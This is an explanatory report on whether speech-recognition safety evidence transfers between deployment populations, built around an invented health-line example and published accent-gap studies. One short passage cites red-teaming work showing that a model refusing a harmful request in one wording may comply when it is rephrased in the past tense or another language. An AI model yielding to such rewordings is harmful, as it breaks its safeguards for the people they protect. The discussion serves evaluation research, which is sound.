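# How far safety evidence from one deployment population carries over to another

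## What a safety claim says, and about whom

Developers test an AI system on some people in some conditions, and then other people use it in other conditions. When a product moves to a new country, language, hospital or age group, the operator needs to know how much of the test evidence still holds in order to decide what to test again before calling the product safe there. Much of the evidence on this question comes from speech recognition, where researchers have measured how error rates differ between accents, dialects and recording conditions.

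The following example and all its figures are invented. A health service runs a telephone line for people who have symptoms, have questions about their medicines, or need an ambulance. Software transcribes each call, and a nurse works from the transcript when she records a dose or sends a crew to an address. Before the line opened, the software's vendor tested it on 2,000 recorded calls from the region. Reviewers found 24 calls, or 1.2 percent, in which the transcript contained an error the nurse would have acted on. This was within the 1.5 percent limit the operator had set. The service now wants to use the same software in a second region, where half the callers speak English as a second language, compared with one in ten in the first region.

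The *tested population* is the people and conditions the existing evidence comes from, in this case the callers in the first region. The *new population* is the people and conditions of the upcoming deployment.

### The parts of a claim

A *safety claim* is a statement that a named version of a system causes a given harm no more often than a stated rate, for stated users in stated conditions. For the first region, the claim could be that version 4 of the software makes a critical error in at most 1.5 percent of calls when residents phone the line from ordinary mobiles and landlines. A *critical error* is a transcription error that changes information that a safety-relevant action depends on, such as a dose or an address.

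The claim has five parts: version, users, conditions, harm and rate. The move to the second region changes the users, and probably the conditions too, if mobile reception is worse there or more people call from the street. The version can change without the operator doing anything. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that many applications depend on models that a third party maintains and may update without notice. The harm changes if the operator starts to care about delayed ambulances as well as wrong addresses.

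The rate depends on how somebody counted. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that a harm rate depends on the test procedure, the scoring rule, the threat the testers had in mind and how they drew their sample, as well as the model. If the reviewers of the 2,000 calls had ignored wrong addresses and counted only wrong doses, the rate would have fallen with no change to the software.

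Changing any of the five parts makes a new claim. Sometimes the old evidence still supports it. For example, a test that supports "at most 1.5 percent" also supports "at most 2 percent". This is less likely when the users change, even if the new users are a subset of the old ones. Suppose that 1,800 of the 2,000 test calls came from first-language speakers and had 18 critical errors, a rate of 1 percent. The other 200 came from second-language speakers and had 6, a rate of 3 percent. In this test, the claim holds for all callers together but not for second-language callers alone.

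Engineers in aviation and nuclear power have long set out such reasoning in a *safety case*, a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given context of operation. Lee and colleagues adapt the practice to AI and describe "constrained" claims, which hold only within stated limits on users, data and conditions. They also want each safety case to declare its thresholds and the events that trigger revalidation. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, likewise want the decision-maker to have a description of both the system and its operating environment. The five-part claim is a short version of the same demand. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, give the longest list of limits. They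 would have regulators require explicit boundaries on tasks, populations, languages, interfaces, tools and model versions, along with evidence that connects the tests to those boundaries.

### From sound to text

A different caller can change the error rate because of how a speech recogniser works. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, describe a common design, the encoder-decoder, which turns sound into text roughly as follows.

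1. The software cuts the sound into short overlapping slices, one every 10 milliseconds, and measures the energy of each slice in about a hundred frequency bands. An average spoken word lasts some 250 milliseconds, or 25 slices.
2. A few network layers merge neighbouring slices, since there are far more slices than words or letters. Whisper, a recogniser from OpenAI, ends up with one item for every 20 milliseconds.
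3. The encoder, a neural network, turns each item into a list of numbers that reflects the sound at that moment and the sounds around it.
4. The decoder, a second network, writes the text piece by piece, a piece being a letter or a fragment of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next piece, given the encoder's output and the text so far.

With *X* for the sound and *y₁ … yₙ* for the pieces of text, the probability of a whole transcript is the product of these steps:

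p(y₁, …, yₙ | X) = p(y₁ | X) × p(y₂ | y₁, X) × … × p(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁, X)

The decoder uses both the sound and its estimates of which text tends to follow which. When the sound is unclear, it gives more weight to those estimates and can produce a fluent sentence with a wrong word in it.

Those expectations come from training, and so does the encoder's treatment of sounds. In the basic method, developers run the recogniser on speech that already has a correct transcript. Each training step computes a penalty, −log p, where p is the probability that the decoder gave to the correct next piece, and adjusts both networks to reduce it. Transcribed speech is expensive, so developers also use other material. *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (Tabrej, Deb and colleagues, 2025) describes two methods. In one, a network first trains on audio without transcripts by identifying masked stretches,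 and then needs only a little transcribed speech. In the other, developers collect audio from the web with whatever imperfect transcripts exist; Whisper's training set held 680,000 hours of it. Recognisers can also draw on written text. According to *Phonemes vs. Projectors* (2026), several recent ones join a pretrained speech encoder to a pretrained large language model, which writes the transcript.

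Training data shapes a model's output, sometimes in odd ways. Whisper's developers report, in a passage that Jurafsky and Martin reproduce, that early versions tended to insert plausible but almost always wrong names for the speakers. Many of the training transcripts named the speaker, so the model learned to supply a name even when nothing in the audio revealed it.

Jurafsky and Martin note that speech recognition is easier when the speaker uses the dialect the system was trained on, and that regional dialects, ethnic dialects and children's speech can be quite difficult for a system trained only on adults who speak the standard variety. Recognition is also easier with a close microphone in a quiet room, and when people are reading aloud or dictating to a machine rather than talking to each other. Nearly all these factors make it harder to transcribe a worried caller explaining a symptom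 to a nurse in a second language on a mobile phone.

### Counting word errors

Vendors usually report accuracy as a *word error rate* (WER). To compute it, a person first writes down what the speaker really said. A program then finds the smallest number of edits that turns this reference text into the software's transcript. There are three types of edit: substitutions, deletions and insertions, or, in the plainer terms of *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026), wrong words, missing words and extra words. *Too Good to Be True* (2026) gives the formula as

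WER = (S + D + I) / (S + D + C)

where S, D and I count the three types and C counts the correct words. The denominator is simply the number of words in the reference text.

Suppose a mother tells the health line, "My son has not taken fifteen milligrams since last night."

| | | | | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Spoken** | my | son | has | not | taken | fifteen | milligrams | since | – | last | night |
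| **Transcript** | my | son | has | – | taken | fifty | milligrams | since | the | last | night |
| **Error** | | | | deletion | | substitution | | | insertion | | |

The mother spoke ten words. The transcript has one substitution, one deletion and one insertion, so the word error rate (WER) is 3/10, or 30 percent. Each error adds 10 points, although the extra "the" is harmless and the other two are serious. Because of the missing "not" and the wrong number, a reader would think the child had taken more than three times the dose his mother mentioned, when he had gone without the medicine. A WER therefore cannot replace the rate of critical errors in the operator's claim, though it may be the only figure the vendor has.

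A WER can exceed 100 percent because extra words count in the numerator but not in the denominator. Testers normally standardise both texts before counting, by dropping "um" and "uh", treating "I'm" and "I am" as the same, and converting numbers and spellings to one form. Two vendors who standardise differently will get different rates from identical transcripts.

### Two ways a population can differ

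According to the American Lung Association, the raw death rate from chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lung disease, is 57 percent higher in Florida than in Texas. The association calls the comparison not entirely fair, because 97 percent of these deaths occur at age 55 or over, and 32 percent of Floridians are that old, compared with 22 percent of Texans. That difference alone would make Florida's rate more than 40 percent higher, even if people of the same age faced the same risk in both states. This is a *change of mix*, in which the groups' shares of the population differ but the rate within each group stays the same. Health statisticians deal with it by age adjustment. The Florida Department of Health explains an age-adjusted rate as the rate a population would have had if its age distribution matched that of a standard population.

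Two states could have identical age profiles, but many more of the old people in one of them smoked for decades. Seventy-year-olds in that state would die of the disease more often, and adjusting for age would not remove the difference. This is a *change of mechanism*, meaning that the rate within a group differs between the two populations.

Statisticians know the change of mix as *covariate shift*. The change of mechanism goes by several names, among them *concept drift*, the term in *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026), a work on credit scoring, and *outcome shift*, the one that Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, prefer. Singh and colleagues split the total change in a system's average error into these two components. For a population made up of groups, with w and r for a group's share and error rate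 in the tested population and w′ and r′ for the same quantities in the new one, the split is

change in overall rate = Σ (w′ − w) r + Σ w′ (r′ − r)

The first sum is the effect of the mix, the second that of the mechanism.

Second-language speakers make up 10 percent of the health line's callers in the first region and 50 percent in the second. If the rates within the two groups stay at 1 and 3 percent, the overall rate rises from 1.2 to 2.0 percent, which is above the operator's limit. The operator can work this out without recording any calls in the second region, provided she knows the shares and trusts the two rates. But if the rate among second-language speakers there is 5 percent, the overall rate is 3.0 percent. Of that 1.8-point rise, 0.8 points come from the mix and 1.0 from the mechanism, and the operator could not have predicted the second part from the first region's data.

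Whether a change is one of mix or mechanism depends on how finely one divides the population. If the statisticians had recorded smoking as well as age, much of the difference between the two imaginary states would have become a difference of mix. Similarly, "second-language speaker" may mean mostly Polish speakers in the first region and mostly Vietnamese speakers in the second. Dividing callers by first language would turn some of the change of mechanism into a change of mix, but it would leave the operator with a large group for which she has hardly any test calls.

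An overall rate can change little even when the rate for one group changes a lot. Singh and colleagues imagine a program that predicts which patients will return to hospital, with an accuracy of 85 percent in one hospital and 83 percent in another. The two-point difference may not matter clinically, but the drop within some group of patients could be large enough to harm them.

### What a test must have

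Researchers distinguish between internal and external validity. Mukundan and colleagues define *internal validity* as whether a study's evidence and design justify its conclusion within the setting studied. (Their use is broader than the traditional one, which concerns claims about cause and effect.) *External validity* is whether that justification extends to the people, circumstances, times and ways of working in which the system will operate. If the vendor had trained the software on some of the same 2,000 calls, the test would lack internal validity, and the 1.2 percent would be doubtful even for the first region. Even if the vendor did everything properly, whether the result extends to the second region is a question of external validity.

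Kaur identifies three requirements for applying test results to deployment. She writes about red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful output from a model, but the requirements apply to any inference from a sample to later use.

*Statistical sufficiency* means having enough cases to tell a real difference from chance. The health line has data from 2,000 calls, but its evidence on second-language callers is 6 errors in 200 calls. A true error rate anywhere from about 1 to 6 percent could easily have produced that result, and the operator would find only the lower end of that range acceptable. Tests that find no failures raise the same difficulty, and Kaur calculates how many cases such a test needs for its result to be meaningful evidence.

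*Distributional validity* means that the test cases resemble those that will occur in use. Kaur shows why adding more cases that lack this resemblance does not help. If all the failures fall on one kind of input, which is very rare in the test and very common in deployment, the test will probably find nothing, while the system fails most of the time in use. Without some assumption that links the two sets of inputs, a test with no failures sets no upper limit on the failure rate in deployment. The operator would therefore need a reason to believe that second-language callers in the two regions are alike in whatever makes the software go wrong. She may well have such a reason, but she can't get it from the 2,000 calls.

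The remaining requirement, *structural generalization*, means that good performance extends beyond the cases tested. Kaur's example is a model that refuses a harmful request in one wording but complies when the same request comes in the past tense or in another language. It has learned to recognise the wording, not the harm. A recogniser can pass a test in a similar way. If the vendor checks doses with forty scripted sentences and adjusts the software until all forty are right, the result is good evidence about those sentences, but much weaker evidence about how the software will handle a caller from either region who says he took "one and a half of the little white ones, the fifteens".

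## Reading the measured gaps between accents and dialects

The health line's operator has only 200 test calls from second-language speakers, so she may want to use evidence from published research. Most of that research compares word error rates for speakers of one accent or dialect with those for speakers of a standard variety, often Mainstream US English. The difference between the two rates is the *gap*.

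Koenecke and colleagues measured the best-known gap in 2020 by running interviews with Black and white Americans through five commercial recognisers. The average word error rate (WER) was 35 percent for the Black speakers and 19 percent for the white speakers, according to Scott, Liang and colleagues (2025) in *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems*. Serditova and Tang (2026) note in *A Sociolinguistic Analysis of Automatic Speech Recognition Bias in Newcastle English* that the WER was still higher for Black speakers when both groups spoke identical phrases, so differences in wording cannot fully explain the gap. The gap also varied by location, and Herron, Richard and colleagues (2026) point out in *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* that Black speakers from Rochester had a WER comparable to that of the white speakers.

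### Have the gaps closed?

Recognisers have improved a great deal since 2020. To check whether the gaps have shrunk too, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 by eight organisations, including OpenAI, Meta, Google and NVIDIA. They looked for collections of English recordings that label each speaker's accent and include standard speakers for comparison, and that the developers had not used in their own tests. They kept four of the 39 candidates and divided them into eight datasets. In seven of these the speakers read aloud, for example from *The Little Prince* or from lists of short sentences written for hearing tests.

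For each dataset, the researchers computed every system's WER on every accent. They then took the accent with the highest average WER and subtracted the standard accent's WER from it. Averaged over the systems, this gap ranged from 9 points between Irish English and Standard Southern British English to 26 points between Vietnamese-accented and US readings of *The Little Prince*.

They calculated the rank correlation between a system's release date and its gap. A value of −1 would mean that every new system had a smaller gap than the one before. They found a statistically significant decline in only two of the eight datasets. One was the British and Irish recordings (−0.75), although the gap there has widened again in the last few releases. The newest system, Meta's Omnilingual from November 2025, has a gap of 9.2 points, the same as the average for the whole period. The other was L2-ARCTIC,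 a set of sentences read by second-language speakers (−0.60), where even the system that did best on Vietnamese-accented speech had a gap of 10 points. In the remaining six datasets, the gap rose and fell with no clear trend. With 16 systems, a correlation must reach about −0.5 to be significant, so the test could have missed a modest decline.

Whether a gap has narrowed also depends on whether it is measured as a difference or a ratio. Roll and Graham (2025), in *Scaling Conformation Bias in Automatic Speech Recognition*, divide the gap by the native speakers' WER and conclude that it grows as systems improve. In their test, native and second-language speakers read the same standard paragraph aloud. The smallest version of Whisper had a WER of 3.6 percent for native speakers and 11.9 percent for second-language speakers, while the large version had rates of 0.9 and 4.2 percent. The gap fell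 from 8.3 to 3.3 points, but as a multiple of the native rate it rose from 2.3 to 3.7. Second-language speakers are still better off with the large version. The ratio can therefore mislead when a safety claim sets a fixed limit, because meeting that limit depends on second-language speakers' own error rate.

### When a newer system does worse

Metzger and colleagues were also interested in steps backwards. For every pair of systems in which *j* came out before *i*, they computed

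d(j → i) = WER(i) − WER(j)

They averaged d over only the pairs in which the newer system was worse, where d is positive, and call the result the *mean degradation*. Here is an example with invented error rates, in percent, for four systems in order of release.

| | System 1 | System 2 | System 3 | System 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Standard accent** | 6 | 5 | 7 | 4 |
| **Other accent** | 20 | 12 | 30 | 15 |

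For the standard accent, System 3 is 1 point worse than System 1 and 2 points worse than System 2. These are the only losses for that accent, so its mean degradation is 1.5 points. For the other accent, System 3 is 10 points worse than System 1 and 18 points worse than System 2, and System 4 is 3 points worse than System 2, so the mean degradation is 10.3 points. The gap between the accents still shrinks from 14 points with System 1 to 11 with System 4. Mean degradation averages only the losses, so it leaves out the improvements and how often losses occur.

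Metzger and colleagues obtained these values, in points:

| Recordings | Worst-served accent | Mean degradation, that accent | Mean degradation, standard accent |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2-ARCTIC, read sentences | Vietnamese | 11.4 | 3.9 |
| L2-ARCTIC, unscripted | Korean | 9.8 | 7.5 |
| Speech Accent Archive | Korean | 11.7 | 11.6 |
| British and Irish recordings | Irish | 16.5 | 8.4 |
| *The Little Prince* | Vietnamese | 3.6 | 2.5 |
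| Declaration of Human Rights | Cantonese | 3.8 | 1.2 |
| Hearing-test sentences, list 1 | Nkore | 11.8 | 2.3 |
| Hearing-test sentences, list 2 | Nkore | 14.1 | 2.7 |

The difference was statistically significant in every dataset except the Speech Accent Archive and the British and Irish recordings. Part of it may arise because setbacks tend to be larger where error rates are higher. If every system's error rate varied by a fifth of its value, setbacks would be 6 percentage points for an accent with a word error rate of 30 percent and 1 point for an accent with a rate of 5 percent. A single bad release also counts several times in the average, once for each earlier system that outperforms it.

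The worst setback in the study appears between models from different developers. On one list of hearing-test sentences, the WER for speakers with an accent from Nkore, a Ugandan language, was 65 points higher with Meta's MMS (May 2023) than with the second large version of Whisper (December 2022). Meta built MMS to cover more than a thousand languages, and its developers reported that Whisper outperformed it on some standard tests. An operator could see such a jump after changing suppliers, or if her vendor quietly replaced the underlying model, but not from installing an update to the same product.

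Smaller gaps also appear between strong systems. NVIDIA's Canary topped a public leaderboard for multilingual systems, with a WER of about 5 percent. On Nkore-accented readings of *The Little Prince*, its WER was 10.1 points higher than that of the 2022 version of Whisper. When one speaker read "draw me a sheep", Whisper transcribed it correctly, but Canary produced "turn me a say".

Metzger and colleagues propose an explanation based on how developers test their models. Developers run each new model on a set of standard recordings, so they notice if it does worse on those recordings. The researchers counted 61 such evaluations in the technical reports for the 16 systems, and only 12 used recordings chosen with accents in mind. The reports on MMS and Omnilingual, which had some of the largest setbacks, included none. This fits the explanation but does not prove it. Canary's developers chose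 three of their nine datasets with accents in mind, and their system still got worse on some accents.

### What the comparison can support

The 16 systems come from different teams, with different training data and aims. Metzger and colleagues acknowledge this and say they want to describe the field as a whole. Their results are therefore good evidence that time alone has not removed the gaps, but weak evidence about how the next version of any one product will perform.

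They also chose the worst-served accent in each dataset, which is a reasonable way to look for harm but tends to exaggerate the gap. The collection with the Nkore speakers has 102 second-language speakers from 21 language backgrounds, or about five per language, and L2-ARCTIC has four. With groups this small, the worst of the 21 ranks last partly because it happened to include a few people who were hard to transcribe. Five new speakers with the same first language would probably show a smaller gap.

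Herron and colleagues give a formula for the number of speakers, n, that each group needs before a gap of size δ is likely to show up as significant:

n > 2 (z₁ + z₂)² σ² / δ²

Here σ is the spread (standard deviation) of error rates between individual speakers, and z₁ and z₂ are 1.96 and 0.84 for 95 percent confidence and an 80 percent chance of detecting the gap. With a spread of 15 points, which Herron and colleagues consider realistic, a study needs about 35 speakers per group to detect a 10-point gap and four times as many to detect a 5-point gap. Recording more sentences from the same few people helps only a little, because it makes the estimates for those people more precise without adding information about others with the same accent.

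The measured gap can also depend on the kind of speech. The hearing-test sentences take less than two seconds to say, so one wrong word can raise a sentence's WER by 15 or 25 points. The only unscripted dataset has 22 samples, and its standard accent consists of a single recording by one of the researchers. Reading aloud is easier to transcribe than talking, but that could make the gap look smaller or larger. In *Quantifying Bias in Automatic Speech Recognition*, Feng, Kudina and colleagues (2021) found that their Dutch recogniser's WER was 13.7 points lower for native speakers when they read than when they talked to a machine, but only 5.5 points lower for non-native speakers, so the gap in that study was wider for read speech.

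Accent research lags behind the software. The newest system in the comparison is from November 2025. *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors produced by an automatic speech recognition system* (Harrington, Wormald and Buckley, 2026) was published in November 2026 but analysed CrisperWhisper, a Whisper variant from 2024. *Linguistic Distance Segregates Latent Representations in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (Cheng, Clemmensen and Das, 2026) used models from 2025 and earlier. An operator who buys a recogniser released in late 2026 may well find no independent accent results for it, and past setbacks are a reason not to assume it is at least as good as its predecessors on every accent.

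### Why an accent raises the error rate

If the operator knew what causes the errors, she could make a better guess about untested accents. Pronunciation is the obvious candidate, and Serditova and Tang traced its effects in detail for Newcastle, a city in north-east England with a distinctive dialect. They ran recorded conversations with 83 local people through Rev AI, a commercial recogniser that had done best of four in an earlier trial. Its average WER was still 32 percent. Two phoneticians then compared the recordings with the transcripts and classified 3,005 errors that they could link to the dialect.

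Pronunciation accounted for 61 percent of these errors and vocabulary for 20 percent. In most of the others, the software replaced a dialect form with a standard one ("me life" became "my life") or mistranscribed local grammar. The largest group of pronunciation errors involved vowels. Some people in Newcastle pronounce "like" with a vowel close to the one southerners use in "lake", and the software wrote "lake". Similarly, "bikes" became "backs", "work" became "wake" and "son" became "soon". A recogniser trained on speakers who use that vowel in "lake" will give "lake" a high probability when a Newcastle speaker uses it in "like", unless the rest of the sentence rules it out.

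The phoneticians excluded errors they could not link to the dialect, so the 61 percent is a share of dialect errors, not of all errors. They also had no comparison group of southern speakers recorded in the same way, so the study doesn't show how much of the 32 percent word error rate is due to the dialect.

Scott and colleagues recorded sixteen people from the Pacific Northwest of the United States, four from each of four ethnic groups, saying individual words inside the phrase "write … today". Everyone read the same kind of list under the same recording conditions, so differences in vocabulary and grammar could hardly have affected the results. In 2022 the researchers ran the recordings through the recognisers of Apple, Amazon, Google and IBM. The average word error rate was 15 percent for the white speakers, 20 percent for the African American speakers, 21 percent for members of the Yakama,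 a Native American people, and 23 percent for the speakers of Mexican descent. The gap between African American and white speakers was 10 percentage points with Google's software, 2 with Amazon's and zero with IBM's.

Scott and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to vowels. Many Americans pronounce "cot" and "caught" alike, for example, and when a speaker kept the two apart, the software sometimes wrote "cot" for "caught". But the counts behind this explanation are very small. Apple's recogniser made 1,854 errors on the African American recordings, and only 13 coincided with one of the three pronunciation features the researchers give figures for. The white speakers also kept "cot" and "caught" apart almost as often as the African American speakers did. The experiment shows that gaps can persist when speakers say the same words, but not that these vowels produce most of the gaps.

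Second-language speakers' pronunciation depends partly on their first language. Cheng and colleagues tested whether error rates rise with *linguistic distance*, a score from 0 to 100 for how unrelated a language is to English. Using six collections of recordings and four speech recognisers, they averaged the error rate for each first language and fitted a straight line against distance. Error rates generally rose with distance in five of the six collections. When the researchers pooled all six and gave each its own baseline, the expected word error rate of a small Whisper model rose by about half for one unit of distance. One unit is presumably the whole span from the nearest language to the farthest, since they rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1.

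They also examined the lists of numbers that the recognisers' encoders produce for each stretch of sound. Even in the later layers, the numbers for second-language speakers remained separate from those for native speakers. An encoder that had learned to ignore accent would produce similar numbers for the same words, whoever spoke them.

Distance is only a rough guide. Within a single collection and recogniser, it explained between 1 and 56 percent of the variation in error rates, and the distance score does not measure how well someone speaks English or how early they learned it. A specific feature of the first language may matter more. Roll and Graham found that one version of Canary had a WER of about 10 percent for speakers of tonal languages such as Mandarin and Vietnamese, in which pitch distinguishes words, and about 5.5 percent for speakers of languages with stress accents. Those tonal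 languages are also unrelated to English, so tone and distance are hard to separate as explanations.

### Gaps that shrink or disappear

In Fair-Speech, the sixth collection that Cheng and colleagues used, the relationship was reversed, with lower WER for speakers whose first language was more distant. The collection contains commands to a smart speaker from 593 people in the United States. Many of the second-language speakers evidently sounded American, because when Cheng and colleagues asked four listeners to tell native from non-native speakers, the listeners were right only 59 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

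Herron and colleagues analysed the same recordings and found another reason. Before they matched speakers on other characteristics, several non-native groups had a lower than average WER, men had roughly twice the WER of women, and people aged 31 to 45 had a higher WER than other age groups. The sex and age differences largely disappeared when the researchers compared people who were alike in every other recorded respect. Black speakers still had a higher WER with all three recognisers tested. Native speakers had looked worse than some non-native groups because they included the Black speakers. Once the researchers separated native speakers by ethnicity, being a native speaker no longer had a consistent effect.

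*False positive bias in AI-powered speech-based cognitive screening for multilingual English speakers* (2026) reports no significant difference in WER between people in Britain who speak only English and those who also speak other languages (p = 0.14). Two of the three recognisers did worse on speakers of Somali, and the third was consistent across languages. A non-significant result can mean there is no gap or that the study was too small to detect one. The study is still a useful counterweight because its multilingual participants lived in Britain and are closer to the health line's callers than students reading aloud in an American laboratory.

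The differences in how accurately YouTube captions Spanish dialects may reflect the recordings more than the dialects. *Dialect and Gender Bias in YouTube's Spanish Captioning System* (Jimenez and Kern, 2026) compared automatic captions for speakers from seven Latin American places. The WER ranged from 16 percent for Puerto Rican women to 24 percent for Argentinians. Chilean Spanish, which other Spanish speakers often find very hard to follow, was in the middle at 22 percent. But when Jimenez and Kern added each recording's loudness to their statistical model, loudness was a significant predictor and the countries no longer were. The comparison has other weaknesses: the Mexican speakers were giving talks while the others mostly worked from a script, and the Puerto Rican group consisted of five women recorded outside Puerto Rico.

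Individuals also differ widely within a group. Harrington and colleagues studied five minutes of conversation from each of thirteen young men from Bradford and Leicester, some of them from Punjabi-speaking backgrounds, and found that errors made up about 10 percent of the transcribed content. The best systems on a public leaderboard have a word error rate of around 4.4 percent, but the difference may not be due to accent because the leaderboard figure includes read speech. On spontaneous speech alone, the top system's error rate is between 5 and 12 percent, depending on the recordings, so the error rate for thirteen men with southern accents might have been no lower.

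In a companion analysis of the same men, *Investigating the effect of spontaneous speech features on by-speaker automatic speech recognition performance*, Wormald and Harrington (2026) report that the recogniser did best with Nihal, who has a Punjabi background, and worst with Matthew, who does not. This is the opposite of what one would predict from language background alone. They attribute Matthew's result largely to a combination of features of his speech, including his pattern of hesitations.

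### Comparing software with human listeners

All these comparisons use a standard accent as the baseline. Another possible baseline is how well people understand the same recordings. In *Benchmarking Human and Automatic Speech Recognition of Diverse Speech* (2026), Huisman, Popa and colleagues had native Dutch listeners and current speech recognisers transcribe the same recordings of Dutch children, older Dutch adults, and speakers of Flemish, the Dutch of Belgium. The recognisers performed about as well as the listeners and in some cases better, and a Google product for telephone speech performed best. Differences related to age, regional accent and utterance length were slight.

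If people also make more mistakes with Flemish than with the Dutch of the Netherlands, part of the software's gap between the two comes from Flemish being harder for those listeners to understand, and the operator would not remove that part by going back to human transcribers. In an extreme case, neither human transcribers nor software is any use. In *Comparing Human and Automatic Recognition of Dutch Dysarthric Continuous Speech*, Zhang, de Groot and colleagues (2026) tested listeners and three recognisers on one speaker with severe dysarthria, a disorder that makes speech slurred or weak. The listeners and the recognisers both had an average word error rate above 70 percent. A caller with speech like this needs another way to reach the service, however well the software works for everyone else.

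The Dutch result does not extend to second-language speakers, because Huisman and colleagues did not include any. The older Dutch recogniser did worst on these speakers. Feng and colleagues found that, on read speech, even children, the worst-recognised native group, had a WER about 20 points lower than the best-recognised non-native group. The new comparison is also small and preliminary. For the Flemish part, Popa's *How good are humans at recognizing Flemish speech compared to AI-based ASR systems* describes a test with 40 speech samples, ten from each region. When Huisman and colleagues compared their selection of recordings with the full collection it came from, they found that the choice of recordings influenced the conclusions.

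A listener in an experiment also works under worse conditions than a nurse on the telephone, who can ask the caller to repeat a dose. A nurse who listens while the software transcribes may catch errors that someone reading only the transcript would miss. The right human baseline for the health line is therefore how nurses recorded calls before they had the software, including their ability to ask callers to repeat themselves.

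Human listening also limits the measurements, because a WER treats a person's transcript as the truth. The three linguists who checked the Bradford and Leicester recordings could not make out 69 passages. The software produced text for 57 of them. The linguists had to leave these passages out of their error count, but a nurse would see 57 pieces of text with nothing to show that they might be guesses.

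### From a published gap to an untested accent

If the operator learns that many callers in the second region speak Vietnamese at home and looks up the gap for Vietnamese-accented English, she will find several figures. The gap averages 26 points in the readings of *The Little Prince*, but only 10 points for the best system on the L2-ARCTIC sentences. Each figure depends on the speakers, recordings and recognisers tested, so she cannot add either one to her vendor's error rate. Neither figure is a rate of critical errors.

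She could try to predict the WER for an untested first language from that language's distance from English. Even in the collection where distance worked best, it explained 56 percent of the variation between languages, so the typical error of a prediction would be √(1 − 0.56), or about two-thirds, of the original spread. If WERs for different first languages typically lay 6 points above or below their average (an invented figure), a prediction from distance would typically be off by about 4 points. Where distance explains 1 percent of the variation, predicting from it is barely more accurate than using the average.

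Published rates also leave out some of the most difficult speech. The annotators of *GigaSpeechBench* (2026), a collection of regional speech from Arab and South-East Asian countries, discarded segments that were unintelligible or drowned out by noise. Metzger and colleagues avoided collections with many noisy recordings and, to remove recordings that did not match their text, dropped utterances on which every system failed completely. These steps are sensible for comparing systems fairly, but a health line has to serve callers who are hard to hear or understand.

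A good result on standard English, or on a mostly standard mixture, is poor evidence about any other accent, since published gaps of 10 points or more are common even among recent systems. The operator has reason to expect more trouble with speakers who have strong regional vowels or whose first language is unrelated to English. The Newcastle errors also suggest listening for pairs of words that sound alike in the local accent and would lead to different actions if the software confused them.

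But these expectations about groups can fail even when the label stays the same. Koenecke and colleagues found a large gap between Black and white speakers overall, but almost none for the Black speakers from Rochester. Vietnamese speakers who grew up in the second region could differ just as much from those who arrived last year.

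## Separating the effects of bilingual speech, noise and recording conditions

Suppose the operator obtains a hundred calls from second-language speakers in the second region, and the software's word error rate (WER) on them is 21 percent, compared with 8 percent for first-language speakers in the first region. (Both figures are invented.) She cannot tell from this 13-point gap what caused the extra errors. The new callers have different accents, and some mix English with another language. They may also hesitate more, or call from noisier places on worse connections.

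She needs to separate these causes because they have different remedies. She can change the software's language setting or pay for a better telephone connection, but she can't change how people pronounce English. The causes also may not occur together elsewhere. A third region could have the same languages but much quieter calls.

### Accented English and mixed languages

A Vietnamese speaker who phones in accented English is using one language. *Code-switching* means moving between languages within a conversation or a sentence, for example by describing a symptom in English and naming the medicine in Vietnamese. Either can lead a multilingual recogniser to pick the wrong language. Feng, Tan and Pilanci (2026), in *Convex Low-resource Accent-Robust Language Detection in Speech Recognition*, describe how this spoils the transcript in recognisers such as Whisper:

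1. Before the decoder writes anything, the software estimates which language the caller is speaking and gives the decoder a marker for that language.
2. The decoder treats the marker as the start of the text, so a marker for Malay makes Malay words far more probable than English ones.
3. The transcript comes out in Malay, although the caller spoke English.

One study tested a small version of Whisper on 1,000 recordings for each of about two dozen English accents and counted how often the model identified the language correctly.

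| Accent label | Identified as English (percent) |
|---|---|
| Midwestern US | 100 |
| Non-native speaker (first language not given) | 99.6 |
| India and South Asia | 96.7 |
| Welsh | 91.8 |
| Singaporean | 75.2 |
| Filipino | 74.5 |
| Malaysian | 61.4 |

A second-language accent evidently isn't enough to cause the failure, since results for recordings labelled "non-native speaker" were almost as good as for the Midwestern ones. The failures are concentrated in a few accents, and Whisper often misidentifies Singaporean English as Malay or Indonesian. Some of the difference may be due to the recordings themselves, which come from several collections.

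In a harder test, with five languages that recognisers easily confuse, the small version of Whisper identified the language correctly in 72 percent of recordings and had a word error rate (WER) of 139 percent. When the researchers replaced only the language detection with their own detector, which was right 97 percent of the time, the WER fell to 32 percent, so most of the original error came from text in the wrong language. The large version of Whisper identified the language correctly in 80 percent of recordings, and the better detector reduced its WER from 40 to 29 percent.

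Feng, Tan and Pilanci also asked five people in Singapore to play hotel guests and make requests to the front desk in English. Whisper transcribed 59 of the 595 requests in the wrong language. One of these transcripts is a string of Malay or Indonesian words that includes "seorang" ("a person") six times.

If all callers speak English to the nurse, the operator can prevent this failure by fixing the software's language setting to English. That doesn't solve code-switching. When a caller uses a Vietnamese word, a decoder set to English may replace it with similar-sounding English words or omit it. Whisper's developers also trained it to translate into English, so it may write a translation instead, and the nurse would have no sign that the caller had switched languages.

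Published error rates for code-switched speech vary widely. Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Commercial ASR Systems on Code-Switching Speech*, tested five commercial recognisers on English mixed with Arabic, Persian or German. The best had a word error rate of 13.2 percent. Ashungafac, Awobade and Olatunji (2026), in *AfriSwitch*, tested five recognisers on everyday speech that mixes English with 16 African languages and language varieties. The best averaged 36 percent, and none got below 24 percent on any language. The *AfriSwitch* rates are far higher than those published for the same African languages spoken on their own. But the single-language rates come from carefully prepared recordings, so some of the difference is probably due to recording conditions rather than language mixing.

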